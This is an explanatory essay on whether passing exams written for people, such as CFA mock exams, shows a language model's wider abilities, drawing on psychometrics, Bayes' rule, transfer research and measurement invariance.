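# Whether test results tell us about a language model's abilities as they do about a person's

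## What people conclude from a test result

A test covers a small part of what someone can do, and people use the result to judge much of the rest. Schools, employers and licensing bodies all depend on this inference. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now pass many examinations written for people, and researchers, companies and journalists have begun to make the same inference about them. Specialists in measurement, philosophy and computer science disagree about how far it is sound for models.

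The exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter, a qualification for investment professionals, illustrate what people conclude from a test result, whether a person or a language model took the test. Level III, the last of three levels, combines multiple-choice questions with written answers about building portfolios. In February 2026 half of the candidates passed it, against an average of 51% over the past decade, according to Bloomberg's *CFA Final Success Rate Stays at 50%, Below Test’s Decade Average* (2026). An employer who meets someone who passed will expect her to have many abilities that the exam didn't test, such as explaining a loss to a client or noticing that a figure in a spreadsheet cannot be right.

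*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven of nine language models passed all three levels of a set of mock exams with 980 questions. On Level III, where the pass mark was an average of 63%, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 80.3% on the multiple-choice part and 92.0% on the written part when prompted to think step by step. The researchers concluded that such models surpass the expertise that an entry-level to mid-level analyst needs. The evidence is limited because the questions came from practice sets and another language model marked the written answers. Even if the models had done just as well on the real exams with human examiners, the conclusion about analysts would still go beyond what the researchers measured, because they didn't observe the models doing an analyst's work. CFA Institute (2026) also requires human candidates who pass Level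 III to have work experience before it awards them the charter.

A language model's preparation for a test is very different from a person's. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge body of human-written text, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes. For each word, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word the writer used, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. The resulting program can continue almost any passage, including an exam question. People then rate the model's answers, and the developers reward the kind that people prefer. "Reasoning" models also train on worked solutions, then attempt problems in formal fields such as mathematics and earn a reward when an automatic check confirms the answer, as *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and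 Rathkopf, 2024) outlines. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from this later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises an international scientific assessment.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scoring rules. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) analyses an older style of benchmark that has four parts: a problem, a standard division of the data into training and evaluation examples, a measure of success, and a public ranking. An exam written for people becomes a benchmark once someone runs models on it and publishes the scores.

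### The inference and its reference class

Let A stand for success on a test and B for an ability that the test did not cover. The inference from test to ability is the claim that A makes B more probable. For people, in symbols,

P(B | A, person) > P(B | person),

where the left side is the probability that someone has B given that they are a person and passed the test. How much more probable B becomes is a matter of record. It depends on the reference class, the group of earlier test-takers whose history shows what a pass tends to go with.

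Some invented figures make this concrete. Of 1,000 people who sit a test, 600 have ability B. Of those 600, 450 pass; of the 400 who lack B, only 50 pass. Someone picked at random has B with probability 0.6. Among the 500 who passed, 450 have B, so a pass raises the probability to 0.9. The rise comes from the fact that people with B pass six times as often as people without it (75% against 12.5%). Bayes' rule puts the same point generally, for any kind *k* of test-taker:

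Let A be a test result, B the claim that the test taker has a given ability, and k what we already know about the test taker and the test. The odds of B after seeing the result equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability if the test taker has the ability to its probability if the test taker lacks it:

P(B | A, k) / P(not B | A, k) = [P(A | B, k) / P(A | not B, k)] × [P(B | k) / P(not B | k)].

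The first ratio on the right compares the pass rates of test-takers with and without B. The second is the odds of B before anyone sees a result. Both can differ from one kind of test-taker to another.

Neither logic nor probability theory requires P(B | A, model) to equal P(B | A, person). If models with B pass the test only as often as models without it, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, and a pass doesn't change the probability of B, however hard the test was. P(B | A, model) could also be higher than P(B | A, person). Among people, the ratio is often large because the same learning tends to produce both the tested skill and the related one. We can only find out by observation whether training on text has that effect.

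Someone who doesn't know what a test score has meant for models will usually assume it means what it has meant for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Test makers calibrate psychological and educational tests on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, which does not include language models. The researchers compare using such a test on a model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the device may show a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. This comparison is too strong for exams, because a model that answers a bond problem correctly has solved it, whereas a robot has no pulse. It fits better when the score is meant to measure something behind the answers, such as intelligence. For those scores, the researchers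 ask for evidence that the test works the same way in models as in people (measurement invariance).

A separate reference class of models is hard to build because statistical inference needs a sample that represents a wider population, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether language models form such a population. Human abilities change slowly over decades, but competition quickly replaces old models with new ones, so a pattern among last year's models may not hold among this year's.

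### Performance, ability and related ability

Performance, ability and related abilities are easy to confuse. Performance is what the test-taker did on the day. The ability is what the test is meant to measure, and a related ability is another that people with the first usually have too. In the CFA case, the marks are the performance, command of the syllabus is the ability, and calming a worried client is a related ability.

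Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability "competence". Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because they panic. Many abilities of interest, such as reasoning, are constructs, which means that people can't observe them directly and have to infer them from behaviour. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses "construct validity" to mean whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure.

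A conclusion about a related ability can therefore be wrong in two ways. The performance may not reflect the tested ability, as when someone cheats. Or the test-taker may have the tested ability but lack the related one, as when a brilliant examinee cannot talk to clients. Critics of AI testing often focus on the first problem, but the second can harm an employer just as much.

### Four forms of the inference

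People infer other abilities from a test result in at least four ways. First, they expect someone who can explain a concept to be able to use it. Someone who can say clearly what a bond's duration is (how far its price moves when interest rates change) can presumably work out which of two bonds is riskier. Second, they expect someone who can solve hard problems to solve easy ones, so they trust a prize-winning mathematician to add up a restaurant bill. Third, they expect ability in one field to carry over to another, so they expect a strong physics student to cope with economics. Fourth, they expect someone who passes an exam to be able to do the related job. This last inference is the relevant one for OpenAI's 2023 report that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam.

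The last form depends on the other three. A lawyer or an analyst applies ideas that the exam only asked them to describe, does many small tasks too minor for an exam, and deals with matters at the edge of the syllabus. Evidence against any of the first three forms therefore weakens the fourth, although a model could still do a job well if the job didn't require the abilities it lacks.

All four go well beyond the statistical claim that the score on a random sample of questions predicts the score on further questions from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalization and separate it from extrapolation, the step to other tests. They give three conditions that suffice for generalization: the questions are independent of the model, so it has not trained on them; they are drawn independently from the same distribution; and there are enough of them. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example,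 scored 97.6% on the 540 Level I questions. If we treat those questions as a random draw, the standard error is √(0.976 × 0.024 / 540), or about 0.7 percentage points, and the model's accuracy over the whole source probably lies between 96% and 99%. The formula would be the same for a student or a weighted coin, because it depends on how the questions are drawn and assumes nothing about how the test-taker arrives at answers.

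Even this modest claim can be wrong. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, a well-known benchmark in which programs label photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, though the models' ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small, unintended differences in how the new images were gathered.

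More questions from the same source strengthen the weak claim but do little to support the strong ones. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Suppose an emerald counts as "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Success on a legal benchmark likewise fits the descriptions "reasons well about law", "answers legal questions when the text is supplied" and "recognises patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. These descriptions imply the same results on the benchmark but different results on a memo that requires finding and comparing current authorities,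 so a thousand more benchmark questions of the same type would not show which description is right. We seldom worry about the narrow descriptions with human lawyers, because long experience with lawyers has taught us which description to extend to new tasks.

### Early warnings

Before language models were any good at exams, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) warned in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* against inferring competence from performance. He noted that chess programs had been beating the best human players for years but still could not explain to a learner why a type of move is good, which much weaker human players can do. An image program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy but could not locate the baby in the picture.

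Brooks (2017) added an account of why people get this wrong. Everyone learns to judge other people from small samples of behaviour, and this mostly works. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we go on to ask how to pay on the bus. When we hear that a machine has labelled a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park", we likewise assume it knows what any person who said those words would know, such as the shape of a Frisbee, whether one can eat it, and whether a three-month-old can play. In the notation above, people need P(B | A, model) but use P(B | A, person) without noticing. Brooks later made this the first of his laws in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the resulting estimate is usually far too high.

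In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in a 2021 volume from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Ernest Davis argued that people design human tests to tell human beings apart, so the designers take for granted whatever all human beings share. Hardly any exam checks common sense, and none gives marks for an honest "I don't know". Davis wrote that we can conclude with some confidence that a person who does well on a test knows the material, but that the same conclusion about an AI system is "altogether unreliable".

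The examples in these warnings are out of date. Davis pointed to a program that could answer a school science question about melting iron but might not be able to say whether a watermelon can be folded. He also described translation programs that could not answer a question in French, and a search engine that could identify the largest American state and give the population of Alaska but could not combine the two. Current language models can do all of this, and can answer Brooks's Frisbee questions. Brooks's later assertion that language models cannot reason at all is hard to reconcile with the progress in mathematics and programming that heise online reports. The same summary says that models that excel in complex settings still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects, so their abilities are still uneven, though on different tasks.

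Davis's argument about tests still holds without his examples, because it rests on how people make exams. Jeremy Roschelle, a learning scientist writing for Communications of the ACM, explains that test makers try out candidate questions on a sample of students, keep the ones that separate stronger students from weaker ones, and discard the rest. They therefore drop any question that every student answers correctly. As a result, the finished exam has the fewest questions on abilities that everyone has, and a test-taker that lacked one of them might lose no marks. This remains true as models improve. But the argument does not show that a given model lacks these abilities. It leaves P(B | A, model) unknown rather than low, and tests that ask models the omitted questions directly can provide the missing information.

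A failed test needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed one. The shopper who gives up on the assistant after one wrong answer is also relying on past experience with people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one failed test does not prove that a model lacks a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. However, the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

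## Why success on a hard test says so much about a person

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and this accounts for much of what a single exam result can tell us. The English psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern among 33 boys at a preparatory school in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He used correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together. The boys had marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, and each subject's average correlation with the other three ranged from 0.67 for mathematics to 0.77 for Classics. Boys who could tell apart two nearly identical tones also tended to get better marks, with correlations from 0.45 for mathematics to 0.66 for Classics. Musical talent correlated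 more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with telling tones apart (0.40).

Scores on all the tests in a battery correlate positively across test-takers, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It has held up for more than a century. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations among the tests in every one, even in studies by researchers who had denied there was a general factor. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively. Warne and Burningham gathered data from other researchers for *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, and their university,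 UVU, reported that 96.9% of the data sets fitted the pattern. Individual questions fit it less consistently than whole tests do. *g versus c* cites hundreds of published tables in which some pairs of items have low, zero or negative correlations.

A researcher can use a table of correlations between test scores to compute a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation the scores share. Each person gets one number for this factor, and in Carroll's studies that number accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, sometimes more. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a range of 41% to 64%. The rest comes from narrower groups of abilities such as memory or speed, from skills peculiar to one test, and from luck on the day. The statistical method only summarises correlations that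 already exist, and it would find no factor common to all the tests if they were unrelated. Deary and colleagues are therefore right to reject the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that the method makes a general factor inevitable.

A hard test supports a stronger conclusion about a person because passing it places them further above average. If a general factor accounts for 40% of the variation in each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, their scores correlate by 0.4. If the scores also follow a bell curve, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on one test, better than about 84% of people, has a 67% chance of being above average on the other. For someone two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of people, the chance is 81%. That chance rises to over 97% if the correlation is 0.7, like those between Spearman's school subjects.

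If the correlation between two tests is 0.4, we should expect someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one to score only 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. So a brilliant mathematician will probably be better than most people at economics, but probably won't be brilliant at it.

### Four explanations of the positive manifold

Deary and colleagues say the cause of these correlations is still a mystery. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, and each gives a different reason to expect that someone who has passed a test also has related abilities.

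Spearman's explanation was that all intellectual work draws on one fundamental function, or group of functions, and that an exam in any subject is one more estimate of it. Part of his evidence came from 24 village schoolchildren, whose ability to distinguish sounds, lights and weights correlated by 0.38 on average with other people's judgments of their intelligence. Unreliable measurements make a correlation look smaller than it is, so he corrected the figure by dividing it by √(0.55 × 0.25), where 0.55 is the average correlation among the judgments and 0.25 the average among the sensory tests, which gives about 1.02. From this and other estimates near 1, he concluded that the element common to the judgments was identical to the element common to the sensory tests. But no true correlation can exceed 1, which suggests how rough such a correction is with so few children.

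If Spearman was right, the subject of a hard test hardly matters, because success in Latin and success in bookkeeping both depend on the same general factor, so one is evidence about the other. But a century of research has produced no agreement on what that factor is, according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017). The paper compares two interpretations. The factor could be like temperature, which causes the readings on a set of mediocre thermometers, or like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing any of them to do well.

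Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability. If the mind has many small, independent processes and every test draws on many of them, any two tests will overlap. For example, if there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests share 25 on average, and their scores correlate at 25/50, or 0.5. On this theory, passing a test is evidence about a related ability only to the extent that both use the same processes. Critics replied that some very narrow tests are closely related to the general factor, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, neither of which Thomson's theory predicts. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

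*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) revived Thomson's idea and was more specific about what overlaps. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) summarise the theory, all mental tests draw on one pool of general processes, but only tests with similar content also use the same specialised ones. This would explain why two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly with each other than with a test that uses shapes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) identifies the general processes with executive attention, roughly a person's control over what they attend to. Passing a hard exam would then suggest that someone can concentrate on a demanding problem in any subject, but would be weaker evidence of specialised skills in other fields.

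In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities can start out independent and come to correlate because they help one another to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. The researchers call this mutualism and describe it with an equation from ecology:

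dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, where the sum runs over all abilities j other than i.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit that genes and environment set for it, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps it grow. The first term alone gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at Kᵢ, and the second term adds the help from other abilities.

With only two abilities, each helping the other with the same strength c, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁, where x is an ability's level and K is the limit it would reach without the other's help. If c is 0.2 (an invented value), a child with a limit of 100 for both vocabulary and reasoning ends up at 125 in each. A child with a limit of 120 for vocabulary and 100 for reasoning ends up at about 146 and 129, so the higher vocabulary limit raises reasoning too. Across many children whose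 two limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, the final levels correlate by 2c/(1 + c²), or about 0.38. If this is how the correlations arise, success on a test is evidence about a related ability because each helped the other grow.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor is stable from the age of three, before abilities have had much time to help one another. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is mistaken. Correlations alone cannot settle the dispute, because a mutualism model with all links equally strong implies exactly the same correlations as a model in which one common cause affects all tests equally. Van der Maas and colleagues think several explanations are probably true at once. In their combined model, tests overlap, abilities support one another, and a few abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it), have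 more influence than others.

An employer reading a candidate's results doesn't need to answer this question, because all four explanations depend on how human minds are built or how they develop, and this is common to all human candidates.

### Practice on one skill rarely improves distant ones

Someone might suppose that studying hard for one exam makes a student better at much else. People have recommended Latin and chess to schoolchildren for this reason. Psychologists call it far transfer when a skill carries over to an only loosely related field, and near transfer when the fields are close, as when someone who can drive one car can drive another.

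Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, compared chess players with people who don't play. Players scored half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability, and better players scored higher than weaker ones. This comparison cannot separate the effect of chess from the kind of person who takes it up, so Sala and Gobet also pooled experiments in which children and young adolescents trained in chess, music or working memory and were then tested on other abilities and school subjects. The trained children scored higher than the comparison groups by 0.34 standard deviations for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working memory.

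Most of that advantage disappeared in the better experiments, which gave the comparison group a different activity. When the comparison group did nothing special, the trained children may have improved because they were excited or expected to improve. For music, the effect was 0.25 standard deviations against groups that did nothing special and 0.03 against groups with another activity. For working memory training, it fell from 0.18 to 0.05. Only one chess study gave its comparison group another activity, and its effect was 0.10. Near transfer was much more robust. Children who trained their working memory did 0.44 standard deviations better on other memory tasks, even against groups with another activity.

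The result for music is disputed. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalyzed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and argued that it had left out near-transfer effects for some comparisons but not others. In their own analysis, music training had a statistically significant benefit. But they accept that far transfer is generally rare, and report that a meta-analysis of earlier meta-analyses found no effect of training on distant abilities.

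Sala and Gobet explain the high scores of chess players by selection, because abler people are more likely to take up chess and to become good at it. This fits the evidence that players outscore non-players by 0.5 standard deviations, while the one well-controlled chess study found a difference of only 0.10. However, that study tested a course for children, which is very different from decades of tournament play. Long education may do more than a short course. Deary and colleagues think that intelligence leads people to get more education, and that education probably has a smaller effect on intelligence.

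The weakness of far transfer is compatible with mutualism, which needs only weak links between abilities to produce the positive manifold. It also fits an older theory, which Sala (2017) traces to Thorndike and Woodworth in 1901, that learning carries over to the extent that two tasks share elements. A candidate who studied bonds for the CFA exams has learned things that will help her with loans. If she is also good at learning languages, studying bonds probably contributed very little to that. It let her show an ability she already had, and we learn about that ability from her success and how she achieved it.

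### What a hard exam adds

An exam at the end of a long course can show, as a short puzzle test cannot, that someone has learned a whole series of skills, because the later ones make use of the earlier ones. Someone who can find the slope of a curve with calculus can almost always multiply, so a single calculus question gives an examiner evidence about years of earlier mathematics. There are exceptions, because people forget skills they no longer use and make slips in easy sums. But an engineer who has forgotten long division can usually relearn it in an afternoon, so her success with harder mathematics is still a fair guide to what she could soon do.

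A pass is also evidence of understanding because people have limited memory and study time. A pupil could in principle prepare for a test on adding two-digit numbers by memorising the answers for all 8,100 pairs, but learning to carry a digit is far easier. Which way is easier matters to anyone reading the result, because a pupil who has learned to carry can also add three-digit numbers, while one who has only memorised answers cannot. In general, the time needed to memorise every answer grows in proportion to the number of questions the examiner could ask, while the time needed to understand the method hardly changes. Understanding is therefore the quicker way to pass unless the range of possible questions is narrow, as it is when the examiner reuses a few dozen that everyone knows.

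People also choose whether to sit a hard exam, and schools and professional bodies choose whom to admit. Candidates for Level III of the CFA exams, for example, have already passed two others. In terms of Bayes' rule, this selection raises the odds that someone has the related ability before the result arrives. Suppose again that people with ability B pass a test six times as often as people without it. If 20% of the general public have B, the odds before the test are 1 to 4, and a pass raises them to 6 to 4, a probability of 0.6. If 60% of the candidates have B, a pass raises the probability to 0.9. Some of what people credit to an exam is therefore due to the earlier selection, and even candidates who fail Level III know much more about finance than most people do.

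### The common-cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave a general account of inferences like these in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Hofer-Szabó quotes his example in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: two lamps in a room go out at the same moment. Both bulbs burning out at once would be a strange coincidence, so we look for a blown fuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the exact version. Suppose that A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Then A causes B, or B causes A, or both have an earlier common cause C that meets four conditions:

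- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations mean that once we know whether C is present, learning about A gives us no more information about B. Reichenbach says that C "screens off" A from B. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If we know that the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely when the barometer is broken and its mercury doesn't move.

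Passing an exam can be causally connected to a related ability in three ways. The pass may lead to the ability, as when it gets someone a job where they learn how to talk to clients. The ability may help the person pass, as fast reading does in a long written exam. Or the way the person learned may produce both. A student who works until she understands how interest rates affect bonds can answer the exam question and can also notice an impossible figure in a colleague's spreadsheet.

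The principle does not seem to be universally valid, according to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual counterexamples come from quantum physics. A more important limit for exams is that the principle concerns what usually explains a correlation, and cannot show that the common cause was present in a particular case. Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose two leading actors sometimes fall ill on the same night because they have eaten the same bad food. With the figures in the encyclopedia's version, bad food is the cause on about 88% of the nights when both are ill, and on the other 12% they fall ill separately. An examiner likewise can't be certain that a given candidate passed by the usual route.

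*Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also points out that a common cause can produce a correlation only if it is absent in some cases. The positive manifold therefore covers only abilities in which people differ. Abilities that everyone has, which Davis noted exams leave out, add nothing to the correlations. We expect a candidate to have them because she is human, whether or not she passed.

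### A pass by two routes

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on whether people pass by understanding or by recall. Of all test-takers, 20% understand the subject, 1% don't understand it but can recall the right answers, and 79% can do neither. People in the first two groups pass with probability 0.9, and those in the third pass with probability 0.02. People who understand the subject have ability B with probability 0.9, and everyone else has it with probability 0.1. Before the test, the probability that a randomly chosen person has B is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.26.

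Now keep everything the same except the number of people who rely on recall, and let them be 40% of the test-takers, with 20% who understand and 40% who can do neither. The probability of B before the test is still 0.26. For 10,000 test-takers, the expected numbers are:

| Preparation | Recall rare: all | Pass | Pass and have B | Recall common: all | Pass | Pass and have B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
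| Understanding | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Bare recall | 100 | 90 | 9 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 360 |
| Neither | 7,900 | 158 | 16 | 4,000 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,048 | 1,645 | 10,000 | 5,480 | 1,988 |

When recall is rare, a pass raises the probability of B from 0.26 to 1,645/2,048, or about 0.80. When recall is common, a pass raises it only to 1,988/5,480, or about 0.36. The exam is the same in both cases, and exactly as many people understand the subject. Because understanding screens off the pass from B, the result depends only on what share of the people who passed understand the subject:

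P(B | pass) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(understanding | pass).

That share is 88% in the first case and 33% in the second. The probability of B after a pass drops to one half when about 19% of test-takers rely on recall, which is nearly as many as understand.

A harder exam would not necessarily help. If the questions were so hard that nobody could pass without understanding or recall, the probability of B after a pass in the second case would rise only from 0.363 to 0.367, because people who recall the answers would still pass. The examiner needs questions that these people get wrong, such as unfamiliar ones.

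The example treats understanding as all or nothing, but it comes in degrees, so the screening would be incomplete. Among people who understand, those who understand best would be most likely both to pass and to have B. A pass would therefore be slightly stronger evidence of B than the formula implies.

### People who passed by another route

Some people can name the day of the week for almost any date. In most people, this would be a sign of considerable skill with numbers. But the neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about twins who could do it across thousands of years, yet could not reliably add or subtract. Researchers have traced such feats to a mixture of remembering dates and knowing the calendar's regularities, such as the way its pattern repeats every 28 years within most centuries. Someone who spends years absorbed in calendars can learn these without learning the arithmetic that most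 people would need. Some other calendar calculators are competent at arithmetic, so even within this group the skill alone does not show what else a person can do.

Coaching can raise an ordinary person's test score without much improving the other abilities that usually go with it. Van der Maas and colleagues note in passing that training can seriously bias the measurement of intelligence, and the working-memory experiments show how. The trained children did much better on other memory tasks but hardly any better on more distant abilities and school subjects. Untrained children with memory scores that much higher would usually do better in those areas too, so a psychologist who didn't know about the training would expect too much of the trained children.

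Whole school systems can do the same when teachers prepare pupils for one particular test. Around 1990, Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a large American school district that had replaced its standardised mathematics test with another of the same kind. Average third-grade scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years as teachers became familiar with it. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, scores on it had fallen by roughly as much. The pupils' knowledge of mathematics had probably not changed by half a year each time. Part of each high score reflected preparation for the current test's particular questions and formats.

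The physicist Richard Feynman described a more extreme case in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985). While teaching in Brazil in the early 1950s, he watched an oral entrance exam for an engineering school. One excellent candidate correctly said that light passing at an angle through a sheet of glass comes out parallel to its original path but shifted to one side, and he calculated the shift. Afterwards Feynman held up a book, asked him to imagine that it was made of glass, and asked what would happen to the image of something seen through it if it were tilted. The candidate said that the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, as it would in a mirror, even though he had answered nearly the same question correctly a short time before.

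Feynman concluded that students were memorising textbooks without connecting the sentences to anything in the world. The exams tested recall of those sentences, so memorising was the easier way to pass, as it was for the 40% in the invented example. We can't infer how many Brazilian students had learned physics this way from one visitor's recollection, published three decades later. But Feynman also recalled that when he presented his criticisms at the end of the year, two students who had done well in his class said they had not gone to school in Brazil. A professor he had praised then said that he had studied in Brazil during the war, when the teachers had left the university, and had learned his physics alone from books.

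## What must hold for the conclusion to carry over to a model

Feynman's Brazilian students could earn good marks without the understanding that most examiners would infer from those marks. Psychologists face a similar problem whenever they give a test developed for one group of people to another, and they have worked out what must be true for a score to mean the same thing in both groups. These conditions apply equally to language models.

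### When a score means the same in two groups

Psychologists often start from a simple model of how a test-taker's score on each question comes about. In the version that Sühr and colleagues use,

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢ·ξ + eᵢ.

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i, and ξ is the test-taker's level of the trait the examiner wants to measure. The intercept aᵢ is the score we expect from someone whose trait level is zero, so it is higher for easier questions. The loading lᵢ is how many more marks we expect from someone whose trait level is one unit higher. The error eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, such as luck or tiredness.

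Suppose a question about bonds is worth 10 marks, ξ is command of finance, and the average candidate's level is zero. If the intercept is 6 and the loading is 1.5, we would expect 6 marks from an average candidate and 9 from a candidate two units above average. Each part of the equation could be different for models. If models had read so many explanations of bonds that even one with a poor command of finance could score 9, the intercept would be higher. If every model scored 9, the loading would be zero, and we could not use the question to tell which models had a better command of finance. If a model's answer depended on small changes in wording, the error would vary more.

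Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, defines the condition under which none of this matters. A test has measurement invariance if, for every trait level y and every group g,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of scores. Once we know someone's trait level, learning which group they belong to tells us nothing more about how they are likely to score. In Reichenbach's terms, the trait screens off the group from the score. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as the whole difference comes from the trait.

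Researchers often settle for less than this. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, distinguish three grades of invariance:

| Grade | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Loadings | How strongly scores depend on the trait |
| Strong | Loadings and intercepts | Also the groups' average trait levels |
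| Strict | Loadings, intercepts and the variance of the errors | Also what an individual score implies about the trait, if the groups have the same spread and average |

The variance of the errors matters when a test has a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70, and a person and a model both have a trait level with an expected score of 60. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 for people and 10 for models, the person has about a 2% chance of passing and the model about 16%. Meredith considered such differences unfair in hiring, because equally qualified applicants from two groups would have different chances of passing.

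Measurement invariance can fail even between groups of people. Culpepper and colleagues studied students at 176 colleges and universities who had taken the SAT, an American admissions test. On the mathematics part, Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same level of the underlying trait. The researchers rejected measurement invariance in 74.5% of the student cohorts when comparing Black and White students, and in 29.9% when comparing Hispanic and White students. They did not find such differences on the writing part. These results depend on the assumption that at least one of the measures works the same way in every group. But if a mathematics test can work differently for students at the same college, we can't take for granted that it works the same way for people and language models.

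Meredith starts with a population for which the measurement is already "deemed appropriate", then asks whether it works equally well in groups within that population, such as men and women. People and language models may not belong to any such population. Before asking whether a test measures a trait equally well in both, we need some reason to think that models have the trait.

### Equal correlations and different predictions

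An employer usually cares less about a trait than about an outcome, such as how well someone will do the job. Psychologists speak of prediction invariance when a single regression line, which gives the average outcome at each test score, is right for both groups. Suppose that the lines for people and models are different:

- People: job skill = 10 + 0.8 × score
- Models: job skill = −30 + 0.8 × score

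At a score of 90, people average 82 in job skill and models average 42. An employer who judges a model by the human line will overestimate its skill by 40 points at this score and every other.

Correlations would not reveal the mistake. A correlation depends on how closely test-takers cluster around their own group's line, so it stays the same if we subtract 40 from every model's job skill. Exam scores could therefore correlate with job skill as strongly in models as in people, and even rank the models correctly, while the employer was 40 points wrong about all of them.

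Prediction invariance is easily confused with measurement invariance. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) criticised researchers who compared the intelligence of different human groups after checking only that the tests predicted outcomes equally well in each. Roger Millsap had shown in the 1990s that the two kinds of invariance usually conflict when groups differ in their average level of the trait.

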